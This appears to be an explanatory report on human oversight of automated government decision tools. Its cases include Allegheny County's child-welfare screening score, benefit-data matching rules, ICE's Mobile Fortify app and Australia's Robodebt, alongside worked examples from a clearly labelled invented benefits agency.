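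Staff investigated 66% of the children with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those who had the label by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among children with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. When the correct score called for the mandatory label, the investigation rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

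The correct score is only a better prediction, so a decision that agrees with it is not necessarily right. Investigators' decisions offer some independent support, because investigators never see the score. Among the children they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Several features of the office probably helped. Screeners had the original call and could open the county's records, which still showed the missing history. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and the study raises the question of whether newer staff would do as well. These conditions limit what another agency can infer. Screeners could catch a miscalculated score because the underlying records were right, whereas HMRC's officials had no such record to open when the travel data lacked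 a return flight.

Staff also missed some errors. They still investigated more than half of the children who had the mandatory label by mistake, and below the top of the scale they showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high. A call that describes a child in danger directly contradicts a low score, but a high score may not seem wrong when the call describes little danger.

### What the evaluations found on accuracy and race

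The county's first evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. Accuracy on this measure rose after the tool's launch, then partly fell back. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate. The tool had no significant effect on consistency among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare.

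Their second evaluation, of the newer model, found modest gains. In the 180 days after an investigation, the adjusted share of children removed from home fell from 8.0% to 5.3%. But removals fell by a similar proportion among children whom the county had to investigate by law, without using the tool to decide, so other policies may explain much of the change. The pandemic also began in the middle of the study period.

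After adjustment, Black children were 5.0 percentage points more likely than white children to be investigated before the tool was introduced and 3.4 points more likely afterwards, a narrowing that was not statistically significant. Among children under the high-risk protocol, the gap fell from 7.1 points to almost zero because the investigation rate rose by about 27 points for white children and about 19 for Black children.

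Rittenhouse and colleagues found a clearer effect, estimating that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children with the same score by 2.7 points, or 46%, and the gap in the highest-scoring group by 83%. They disclose that two of the three researchers had built the tool for the county.

Both comparisons hold the score constant, so they would miss any bias in the score that came from heavier investigation of Black families in the past. The unadjusted figures are less reassuring. In the second evaluation, the raw gap in investigation rates rose from 6.7 to 13.5 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who left out families with an open case, found that the raw gap narrowed by 2.0 points from 10.9. The county's new policy of investigating most reports about open cases might explain some of this conflict.

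The county's 2024 summary says that the tool is reducing racial disparities. This claim is well supported when comparing Black and white children with similar scores, but less settled across all scores. Nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a narrower gap does not show that the right children were investigated.

### Permission to override is not enough

Staff elsewhere have overridden outputs far less often. In Spain, the risk level from VioGén, a domestic-violence tool, influences how much protection the police give a woman. By published accounts, officers could raise the level but not lower it. They followed the tool in 95% of cases, so at most 5% of women received more protection because an officer disagreed.

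A rule that allows only upward changes prevents an officer who dismisses a victim's fear from lowering her risk level. It helps a woman whose level is too low only if officers use it to raise that level. Officers also cannot correct a level that is too high, so they must spend time protecting that woman when they could be protecting others.

Poland's employment offices had a broader rule. From 2014, a computer scored each unemployed person's answers to a questionnaire and assigned one of three profiles, which determined the help that person could get. Staff could change the profile, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

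Override rates depend partly on how accurate each tool is, so they are not a sound way to rank these systems. But a rate below 1% for a short questionnaire about something as complicated as a person's job prospects suggests that pressure from local managers had left staff little of the discretion the rule gave them.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

Some researchers think officials already have too much discretion. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges performed worse than it did, and most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic events.

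Overrides can also be unfair. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that judges in Kentucky departed from low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black. In Maryland, clerical errors had made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

A prediction is only part of the decision. Allegheny's score estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home, but a screener also has to consider what the caller said, whether the family was investigated last month, and how many investigators are free. A screener who declines to investigate for one of these reasons may fully accept the score, yet a study that judges decisions by the predicted outcome would count that as an error.

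This is a fair objection, but it can be used to excuse almost any decision if officials never have to say which aim they were pursuing. It also doesn't explain why most judges do badly on the outcome that bail decisions are largely meant to address. Lack of feedback may be part of the reason. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners did not normally learn what happened to the families they had sent for investigation or screened out, so they had little chance to improve. The county has since said it plans to give screeners tailored feedback on their overrides.

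Allegheny's published counts allow a rough check on the overrides. Of the 928 children whom staff declined to investigate despite the high-risk protocol, 2.8%, or about 26, were removed from home within 180 days, compared with 9.3% of those they did investigate. In the other direction, investigators accepted for services 54 of the 339 children whose default was no investigation, about one in six. Staff therefore seem to have had some ability to identify exceptions. The comparison is imperfect because an investigation can itself lead to a removal, and some of the 54 may have belonged to families with an open case.

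The dispute matters less for a benefits agency than for a court. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks that predict the future from diagnostic tasks, which concern a present fact that a person could in principle find out. Bail decisions are predictive. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will offend next month, and a statistical model may well guess better than a judge. But a reviewer can use payslips and bank records to establish whether the woman was overpaid last year.

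In the invented figures, if officials had to accept every flag above the threshold, the agency would wrongly find 450 people overpaid. If officials could clear flags, it would wrongly find 22 people overpaid and miss about 138 real overpayments, reducing total errors from 450 to about 160. Officials would have to be much less accurate than this before a ban on overrides made sense.

### An override rule for the invented agency

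The agency's rule treats clearing a flag as ordinary work and puts the extra checks on findings that hurt a claimant.

| Decision | Who may make it | Grounds | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a flag and renew the award | The reviewing official | Evidence in the file, wrong data, or no evidence of an overpayment beyond the score | None |
| Uphold a flag | The reviewing official | Evidence in the file other than the score | An independent second official, if the award would end or the debt would exceed $1,200 |
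| Find an overpayment that the model did not flag | The reviewing official | Evidence in the file | An independent second official |
| Waive some or all of a real debt | The reviewing official, up to $300; a supervisor above that | Hardship, or a mistake by the agency | As in the second column |
| Pause action on every flag from a suspect source | Any reviewing official | A fault that could affect other cases | None to pause; a named manager to resume |
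| Skip a mandatory review | Nobody | None | Not available |

*Invented agency, invented rules.*

Every decision in the first five rows needs a written reason of two or three sentences, entered on the same form in a box of the same size. The official names the evidence or the fault and, if departing from the output, selects one of the four grounds. A supervisor can then see, for example, that officials cited the same employer's wage file in 30 clearances this month, and have someone fix the import.

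Debts have a separate row because the model estimates only whether an overpayment exists. An official who thinks a claimant can't afford to repay should record the overpayment and reduce the debt. If the official instead cleared the flag out of sympathy, the agency would keep paying the wrong amount and would record a correct flag as a false positive.

Managers may not set targets for more or fewer overrides, but they compare officials who receive similar files. If one official clears 95% of flags and another clears 10%, they can't both be right, so the agency has a third person reread a sample of files from each. Officials learn the results of all second checks and appeals in their own cases, feedback that the Allegheny screeners lacked.

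For the woman whose payslips match, the official writes: "All 12 payslips agree with the income on the award. The employer confirmed by phone that there were no other payments." The official selects "a relevant fact the model lacked", signs, and renews the award without asking anyone's permission.

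## Weighing the output against other evidence

The woman's payslips settled her case because they resolved the flagged issue and nothing else in the file contradicted them. Many conflicts are harder to resolve. Suppose another claimant at the invented agency works in a school kitchen and sent in 12 payslips that match his award. The official provisionally finds the award correct, and then the flag appears, showing a second employer. A government wage record lists $2,400 from a warehouse between April and June, but the man says he has never worked there.

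An official could clear a claimant because his payslips are genuine, or send him a debt notice because a government record seems more reliable than his word. Either way, the official would have missed what was wrong with the evidence.

### A procedure for conflicting evidence

The invented agency's officials work through a conflict in this order:

1. **State the fact in dispute.** The official writes a question with an amount and a period: "Did this man receive $2,400 from the warehouse between April and June?" The question "Is the flag right?" is too vague to guide a search for evidence.
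2. **Write down what each item is evidence of.** The payslips show what the kitchen paid him. They would look the same if he had a second job, so they do not contradict the wage record. The record shows that the warehouse reported paying someone under his identification number. The score shows only how often similar awards contain an overpayment.
3. **Check the source, date and identity match.** The wage record has the man's identification number but a different date of birth.
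4. **Check whether the items are independent.** The model used the wage record to calculate the score, so the two together are no stronger than the record alone.
5. **Apply any fixed rule.** The agency does not let officials reduce an award because of a wage record until they have confirmed the amount, so the official phones the warehouse.
6. **Weigh what remains.** The warehouse's employee has the other date of birth and worked weekday mornings, when the kitchen's timesheets place the claimant at the school. The official finds the award correct.
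7. **Escalate if the fact is still unresolved.** If the warehouse had closed and nobody could find its records, another official would take over the file while payments continued.

*Invented agency, invented case.*

Steps 2 to 4 come before weighing because they can eliminate an item or show that two items never conflicted. An official who began by weighing would have compared the man's word with a record of somebody else's wages. The official should also report the wrong identification number, or the same record may produce another flag next year.

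Step 5 depends on somebody having written good rules in advance. American benefits law has three that are worth knowing in detail.

### Confirming a match before acting on it

The Computer Matching Act, which is part of the federal Privacy Act, limits what agencies may do after comparing their databases. In the Department of Justice's July 2025 copy of the statute, an agency may not suspend, end, reduce or finally refuse a federal benefit because of a match until three things have happened:

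- The agency has independently verified the information.
- The person has received a notice that states the agency's findings and explains how to contest them.
- The time for a response has run out. If the programme has no period of its own, the person gets 30 days.

To verify a match, the agency has to investigate and confirm the information it plans to use against the person. For income or assets, this includes the amount, whether the person actually had access to the money for their own use, and when they had it.

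Suppose a match finds $20,000 in a bank account under a claimant's name. The money may belong to her elderly mother, who added her to the account so her daughter could pay the bills. If so, the agency could correctly confirm the balance with the bank and still wrongly treat the money as the claimant's.

The period can matter just as much. A wage record of $9,600 for the year might mean $800 every month, or three well-paid months before the claim began, in which case there may be no overpayment.

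An agency's Data Integrity Board, a committee of senior officials, can waive verification for data limited to the identity of people who receive a federal benefit and the amount the source agency paid them. The board must have a high degree of confidence that the data is accurate. The person still gets the notice and the time to respond. Agencies can also act sooner if waiting might endanger public health or safety.

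Under the Act, the agency that supplies the data must stop sharing records if it has reason to believe the recipient is skipping these steps. A similar law in Britain would have required HMRC to confirm that each parent had really left before stopping Child Benefit, and required the Home Office to withhold the travel data if HMRC failed to do so.

The statute covers matching programmes, so it probably does not apply to a fraud score that an agency calculates from its own files. But the agency can still use the statute's list of what to confirm, which works equally well for a wage record that contributed to a score.

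### Records that count as verified

The rules for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food-assistance benefit, rank some data sources in advance. The table summarises the ranking as of August 2026 in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations.

| Status of the data | Data | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Verified upon receipt | Social Security, disability and old-age assistance, cash welfare and unemployment benefits, as reported by the agencies that run them | Acts on the data, with proper notice to the household |
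| Unverified upon receipt | Wages reported by the Social Security Administration or a state wage agency, and unearned income reported by the tax authority | Confirms the amount, access and period before it reduces or ends the benefit |

The ranking seems to reflect how directly each source knows the facts. An unemployment office knows what it paid out last month, while a wage agency relies on what employers have reported.

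As an exception to the ranking, a state must treat a normally reliable record as unverified if it has information that the record is questionable for a particular household. For example, a household might show that a thief claimed unemployment benefits in its name. Without this exception, officials would have to ignore the best evidence in the file.

A state can verify a wage record by asking the employer, or by writing to the household and allowing 10 days for a reply. The Missouri Department of Social Services' *Acting on Unclear Information From Certain Data Matches* (2023) requires staff to treat most matches as unclear and to give the household a chance to explain. The procedure is weakest when a household does not reply. The state then sends a notice that it will cut or end the benefit, so a family can lose food assistance over a record that nobody confirmed.

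SNAP's rules also provide that resembling the profile of an error-prone household does not count as a lack of verification. The passage concerns cases where documents are insufficient, but the principle applies well to fraud scores. It implies that a state should not reject good payslips because a model gave the household a high score.

When an applicant matches a record in a database of people disqualified from SNAP, the state must check the record with the household or with the state that created it. If the originating state has no documents to support the record, that state must remove the record from the database, so the applicant doesn't have to dispute the same record again in another state.

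### Differences that do not change the result

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, has a rule for when to pursue a discrepancy between two income figures. According to the eCFR's *Use of information and requests of additional information from individuals*, the figures are "reasonably compatible" if both are above the applicable limit or both are at or below it. If they are, the state must decide without asking the person for more information.

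Suppose the limit is $1,800 a month.

| Income the applicant reports | Income in electronic data | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,300 | $1,750 | $450 | Compatible: both figures are within the limit |
| $1,780 | $1,820 | $40 | Not compatible: the state must seek more information |
| $1,900 | $2,600 | $700 | Compatible: both figures are over the limit |

*All figures invented.*

The $40 gap needs an explanation and the $450 gap does not, because only the $40 gap leaves doubt about whether the applicant's income is within the limit to qualify. The state can resolve that doubt by accepting a statement that reasonably explains the difference, such as that the applicant lost a weekend shift after her employer last reported her wages. It may ask for documents only if electronic data are unavailable and setting up a data match would not be effective. It may not refuse or end coverage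 because of the electronic figure until it has sought this information and given the person notice and hearing rights.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an American research institute, encourages states to use the flexibility these rules allow. When states request fewer documents, they make decisions faster, and fewer eligible people lose coverage and have to reapply.

The invented agency's awards vary with income, so it could not copy the Medicaid test unchanged. If an award falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar earned, the $450 gap changes the award by $225 a month (invented figures). The agency's threshold for pursuing a conflict should therefore depend on how much the difference changes the award.

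The test has not changed recently. In mid-August 2026, the latest amendment listed for this section was from April 2024, although the eCFR had shown changes elsewhere in Medicaid's eligibility rules in July.

### Counting each fact once

Fixed rules rarely settle everything, and probability can help an agency weigh the remaining evidence. In band A, 35% of renewals contain an overpayment. Suppose a verified payslip supports the claimant in 90% of the renewals without an overpayment and 10% of those with one.

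Band A has 1,300 correct renewals and 700 with an overpayment, so supporting payslips would appear in 1,170 correct cases and 70 with an overpayment. Of those 1,240 claimants, 5.6% would have an overpayment.

The same calculation is easier to extend if it uses odds. The starting odds of an overpayment are 35 to 65, or 0.54. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a piece of evidence appears in incorrect cases than in correct ones, and for the payslip it is 10/90, or one-ninth. Multiplying gives:

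0.54 × 1/9 = 0.06, which is a probability of 5.6%

This works only if the payslip tells the agency something that the score did not already reflect. Suppose the claimant also had an overpayment four years ago, and an official has heard that people with old overpayments are three times as common among incorrect cases. The official multiplies the odds by 3:

0.54 × 3 = 1.62, which is a probability of 62%

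But the model had already used the old overpayment, which may be partly why the claimant is in band A. The official has counted it twice, so the probability should have stayed at 35%.

| Evidence added to the score | Likelihood ratio used | Probability of an overpayment | Is the reasoning sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 35% | Yes |
| Verified payslip | 1/9 | 5.6% | Yes |
| Payslip that nobody verified, which half as many incorrect cases as correct ones would have | 1/2 | 21% | Yes |
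| Old overpayment that the model already used | 3 | 62% | No, it should be 35% |
| Verified payslip and a letter from the same payroll system, treated as independent | 1/81 | 0.7% | No, it should be about 5.6% |

*All figures invented.*

Double counting can also favour the claimant, as the last row shows. If the payroll system has the wrong figure, the payslip and the employer's letter will both be wrong. Official databases can have the same problem, because a tax record and a wage record may both come from a single employer report.

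An agency can test whether a fact, such as an old overpayment, adds information beyond the score. It takes finished cases with nearly the same score and compares those with an old overpayment to those without. If both groups turned out to be overpaid equally often, the score already reflects the old overpayment. Checking the list of the model's inputs is a good start but isn't enough, because a model that wasn't given the old overpayment may have used something closely related, such as a monthly deduction from the award.

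A missing payslip is harder to interpret. On the figures above, 760 people in band A would have no supporting payslip, and 83% of them would have an overpayment. The other 130 would have correct awards, and their payslips may be missing because their employers keep poor records.

Few agencies know these ratios for their own cases, and reviewers at the invented agency never see the score. The calculations are more useful to the people who design the procedure. For example, they suggest that verifying one payslip can do more to resolve a case than collecting three documents from the same payroll office.

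### Why a probability does not prove an overpayment

An agency should not treat the score alone as enough to establish an overpayment, even if it has to show only that an overpayment was more likely than not. In the upper half of band A, 55% of renewals contain an overpayment, so the score alone would meet that standard for all 1,000 people in the group. That would include the 450 whose awards are correct, and the agency would need no evidence of anything a particular person had done.

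A payslip depends on what happened to this claimant in a way that a score usually does not. Like all evidence, it is still a matter of probability, since employers make mistakes and some payslips are forged. But if the kitchen had paid the man $400 more in March, his March payslip would probably show it. His score would change only if the model received the March figure, because the rest of the score comes from features he shares with many other people.

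A score also doesn't establish what the agency must legally show to claim money back: how much the man was overpaid, in which months, and whether the rules count that money as his income. Even with a 99% probability of some overpayment, the official would still not know whether the man owed $150 or $3,000. The Computer Matching Act avoids this problem by requiring agencies to confirm specific information about the individual.

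An agency can still use probability to decide how thoroughly to investigate. At 35%, phoning an employer is probably worth the time. If a verified payslip then lowers the probability to 5.6%, an official who sees no other sign of a problem can reasonably stop.

### Rankings, judgement and a second official

Agencies can resolve conflicts by ranking sources in advance, by letting an official weigh each case, or by adding another decision-maker. Each method has a weakness that another can partly correct.

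A fixed ranking of sources is quick to apply and treats similar cases alike, and claimants can find out beforehand which records will count. But a source that is right about most people can be wrong about a particular claimant. The ranking also has to be specific to the fact in dispute, because an unemployment office's records are excellent evidence of what it paid but poor evidence of whether the claimant was secretly working.

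Case-by-case weighing can deal with the stolen identity or the joint bank account, but it is slower, and two careful officials may disagree. Officials may also compromise between the output and the other evidence, as many participants did in the Spanish experiment by Agudo and colleagues. An official who split the difference between a debt of $0 and one of $2,400 would bill the man $1,200, an amount that no evidence supports.

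A second decision-maker helps most when the evidence is unclear, but the agency then needs a way to resolve disagreements. The EDPS recommends a formal escalation mechanism with a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, a route to senior management. Its checklist leaves the design of the tie-breaker to each institution.

The simplest option is to have a third official review the disputed findings. Of the roughly 125 findings that second officials at the invented agency would dispute, about 103 are real overpayments. If the third official were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, they would restore about 77 of these and confirm only about one wrong finding. The reviews would take about 93 hours. But a faulty record could mislead all three officials, so step 4 has to come before any vote.

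The invented agency gives the third official the evidence and both sets of reasons, but not the colleagues' names or the score. If this official cannot establish the fact either, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. When the same kind of conflict recurs, a senior manager decides whether the agency needs a new fixed rule.

The EDPS would also escalate disagreements between a person and a "high-confidence" system. This could reveal a mistake by either, but if officials have to involve a manager whenever they reject a high-confidence output, accepting it becomes the easier choice, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool. The invented agency lets the official's decision take effect and has a manager examine a sample of these disagreements afterwards.

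### Mobile Fortify and the birth certificate

American immigration officers may have been told to rank evidence in an extreme way. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street.

The officer photographs a face, and the app sends the picture to CBP's system for verifying travellers. If the system finds no match, the officer can take contactless fingerprints and search a second database, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's description of a February 2025 DHS privacy document. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that a match can show a person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has determined they should be deported.

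Common Dreams quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that ICE officials told lawmakers an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He also said an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien.

Thompson's statement is a second-hand account of what officials said, which makes it weaker evidence than a written ICE policy would be. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Thompson directly, and campaign groups make the same claim in a June 2026 report, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. Unless the groups have a separate source, all three accounts count as one piece of evidence.

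In January 2026, DHS defended Mobile Fortify as lawful and said that the app used a high matching threshold and searched only limited immigration databases, and that no court had restricted it. DHS's response is reported in tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article that draws on the Guardian's reporting. As reported, the statement neither confirms nor denies Thompson's account. The department's privacy document, as quoted in a lawsuit, describes officers using the app to determine or verify identity when they do not yet know a person's citizenship.

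404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App* reports that Thompson and two other congressional Democrats asked the Homeland Security secretary to explain the app's legal basis and databases. On 15 January 2026, House Democrats introduced a bill to ban the app except at official border crossings. Neither step is a finding by Congress about what officers do with birth certificates. In February, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that DHS's public inventory of AI systems contained the required information. But the inventory gives little detail about how well the enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*.

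As of early October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a match may outweigh a birth certificate. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026, alleging more than 100,000 uses of the app in the field and that an agent pointed a phone at a 16-year-old who said he was a citizen but did not have his school ID with him (Biometric Update, *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*). A lawsuit in Maine concerns people who observed ICE's operations, not birth certificates (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*).

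There is better evidence that the app makes mistakes. A CBP official testified that it returned two different names, both wrong, for a woman detained in Oregon, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. This one case shows that a match is not definitive, though it does not establish an error rate.

A match and a birth certificate are also evidence of different things. The match suggests that a face resembles a photograph in a government record, and the officer must still rely on that record being correct and current. The certificate is strong evidence that a named person was born in the United States, but it usually has no photograph, so someone could use a borrowed or forged certificate. If the two conflict, an officer who ignores the certificate can't find out whether the app matched the wrong person, the record is wrong, or the certificate doesn't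 belong to the person holding it.

Even a very accurate app would not justify ignoring a birth certificate. In an invented example, officers scan 90,000 citizens and 10,000 people who are in the country unlawfully. The app wrongly matches 450 of the citizens to someone else's immigration record and correctly matches 9,000 of the people in the country unlawfully, so about 95% of its matches are right. Suppose 60% of the wrongly matched citizens can produce a birth certificate, compared with 1% of the people it matched correctly. Then 270 citizens and 90 others would have both a match and a certificate, so 75% of that group would be citizens.

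The real proportions are unknown, and an officer in the street has less time than a benefits official. But the federal government already requires more care in food assistance, where the stakes are lower. Under SNAP's rules, if an automated check does not confirm an immigrant's document, the state must send a copy to the immigration service for a second check. The state may not delay, refuse or reduce the person's food assistance because of their immigration status while it waits for the answer.

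Cox (2026) reports in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE plans to give a facial recognition app that verifies immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Officers at those agencies will need a written rule for what to do when someone they have scanned produces a birth certificate.

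## Notice, the person's own evidence and the burden of proof

In the invented example, the kitchen worker kept his award because someone at the warehouse answered the agency's phone call. If nobody had answered, the agency would have had to ask him about the $2,400 in the wage record. He would have had little to send, since nobody can produce payslips from a job they never held. If the agency treated the missing payslips as an admission, it would then bill him on the basis of another person's wages.

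Whether that happens depends on what the agency writes to him, how long he has to answer, and who loses if the facts stay unclear. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment system handled all three badly, on a very large scale.

### Before the decision and after it

A claimant's evidence can reach an agency before it decides or only afterwards. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes "human involvement", which is an official's part in making the decision, from "human intervention", which is an official's review that a person can request after a solely automated decision with significant effects.

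Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires human intervention as one of the safeguards for those decisions. Spot checks do not count, because the person affected must be able to start the review.

Another safeguard is information about the decision, which must be specific to the person's case. A general privacy notice is not enough. The ICO's draft advises organisations to explain which factors contributed, whether profiling was involved, whether another organisation's data influenced the result and what the effect will be. In the Child Benefit rollout, a parent who read "our data show a flight out of Belfast on 3 August and no return" could have replied with a boarding pass showing that she came back through Dublin, but a parent who read only "We have reviewed your entitlement" would not have known what evidence to send.

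An official who intervenes after a decision should meet the same criteria as one involved before it, and should also consider any new evidence the person sends. The agency has one month to act on a request, and can take two more if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. However, the draft does not require payments to continue while the person waits. A claimant who objected on 1 March, the day their benefit stopped, could wait until June for an answer even if the agency met its deadline.

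The safeguards also do not apply if an official was meaningfully involved before the decision, even if that official never heard from the claimant. Ordinary rights of appeal usually remain, but they too come after the decision. The invented agency therefore asks for the claimant's evidence before deciding and has a different official handle any later challenge.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a fact unresolved. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. The invented agency sets both for each kind of decision.

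| Decision | Who must prove the facts | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Grant a new award | The applicant, with help from records the agency can obtain | More likely than not |
| Reduce or end an award | The agency | More likely than not, on evidence about this person |
| Demand repayment | The agency | The same, for each month and amount |
| Add a fraud penalty | The agency | Clear evidence that the person knew a statement was false |

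*Invented agency, invented rules.*

The agency has the burden of proof in the last three rows because it is seeking to change the claimant's position and can usually get records from employers more easily than the claimant can. If nobody can establish whether the kitchen worker earned the $2,400, his award stays as it was.

Claimants know their own income best, and someone hiding a second job would benefit from staying silent. The agency can therefore ask a claimant for documents she has, and it can count an unexplained refusal against her if it knows she received the request. But asking for a document is different from making her disprove a debt. A refusal can add to other evidence of an overpayment, but it cannot establish how much she earned in a given month.

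### Robodebt: from a yearly total to a fortnightly debt

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on what they actually earned in that fortnight. Employers report earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often a whole year. To reconcile these figures, Robodebt averaged the employer's total over the fortnights in the reported period and treated the result as the person's income in each one, according to the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

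Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other half. Her employer reports paying her $20,800 for the year.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,600 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
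| Benefit due on her actual income | $0 | $500 |
| Averaged income | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | $150 |

*All figures invented.*

Averaging makes it look as though she received $350 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $4,550, when she actually owes nothing. With the 10% penalty that Robodebt could add, the bill would be $5,005.

If her employer had given the dates she worked, the system would have spread the $20,800 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to specify the financial year. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that averaging suits students especially badly, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

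Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services (DHS) already compared tax and benefit records, and it used discrepancies to choose about 20,000 files a year for manual review. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy led to a debt by default, and it was up to the recipient to prevent it.

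The change happened at one step, when the recipient did not reply, failed to explain the discrepancy or agreed with the employer's figure. The system then applied averaging and raised any resulting debt. Services Australia, as DHS is now called, describes this as using averaging when there were "unexplained differences" between the two sets of figures. Such a difference is a good reason to phone the employer, but it does not establish what the recipient earned in a particular fortnight.

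People who answered honestly could still end up with a debt. The letters asked them to check their employer's name and total earnings, and some people confirmed these details because the yearly total was right. Nobody warned them that the system would then average that total.

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and DHS left the compliance team's phone number off them to push people online. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, a total of 99,404 people.

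### How payslips lost to a tax record

Payslips were the best evidence of fortnightly income, but DHS's website had told people to keep them for only six months, and Robodebt then asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier. Some employers had closed or would not help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that DHS could have requested or compelled the documents itself, so DHS had placed the burden on the party with less power to get the evidence.

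Producing payslips did not always help either. A Senate committee's report, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2022), quotes a worker with unpredictable hours who said officials had told them to guess their fortnightly earnings. After receiving a large debt, the worker sent in some payslips, "but that didn't change a thing". This is one person's account, so it does not show how often officials disregarded payslips. But the debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even someone with every payslip would have struggled to find the mistake.

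### The legal outcome and the money

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Tribunal members later set aside several debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, so other recipients could not easily rely on them.

In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported. The government then settled a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

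In 2020, the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion it had demanded. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, mainly as interest on the money the government had wrongly held (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*).

The class members appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. About 125,000 people will share the compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims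 to be tax free*. That is an average of A$3,800 each. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but payments for individually assessed claims will not start until mid-2028. To receive compensation, people had to respond to a notice by registering by May 2026.

Published totals for the affair vary. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.3 billion, or A$3.1 billion with the written-off debts, so the higher totals probably include money that recipients never paid.

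### Reform in Australia since the Royal Commission

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, including a clear route to review, plain-language explanations online and published business rules. It also recommended that staff not start or continue debt recovery while a person disputes the debt, unless a law expressly allows it. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted these recommendations at least in principle but promised only to consider the new framework.

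Progress since then has been slow. In October 2025, the country's information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, and none had published a policy on doing so. Some of the others may not use their authority, but a claimant has no way to tell.

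In November 2025, the health department introduced a mandatory tool that classifies older people's care needs, and assessors could not override it. A Senate inquiry heard that people had since asked for 834 internal reviews. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the lower house had not yet passed it. The article also reports that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies. A separate disability insurance bill would let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement.

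Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a broader bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require notice, meaningful explanations and human override for high-risk uses. Bills from independents seldom become law without government support, so recipients probably can't rely on these protections soon.

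### Michigan: from a discrepancy to a finding of fraud

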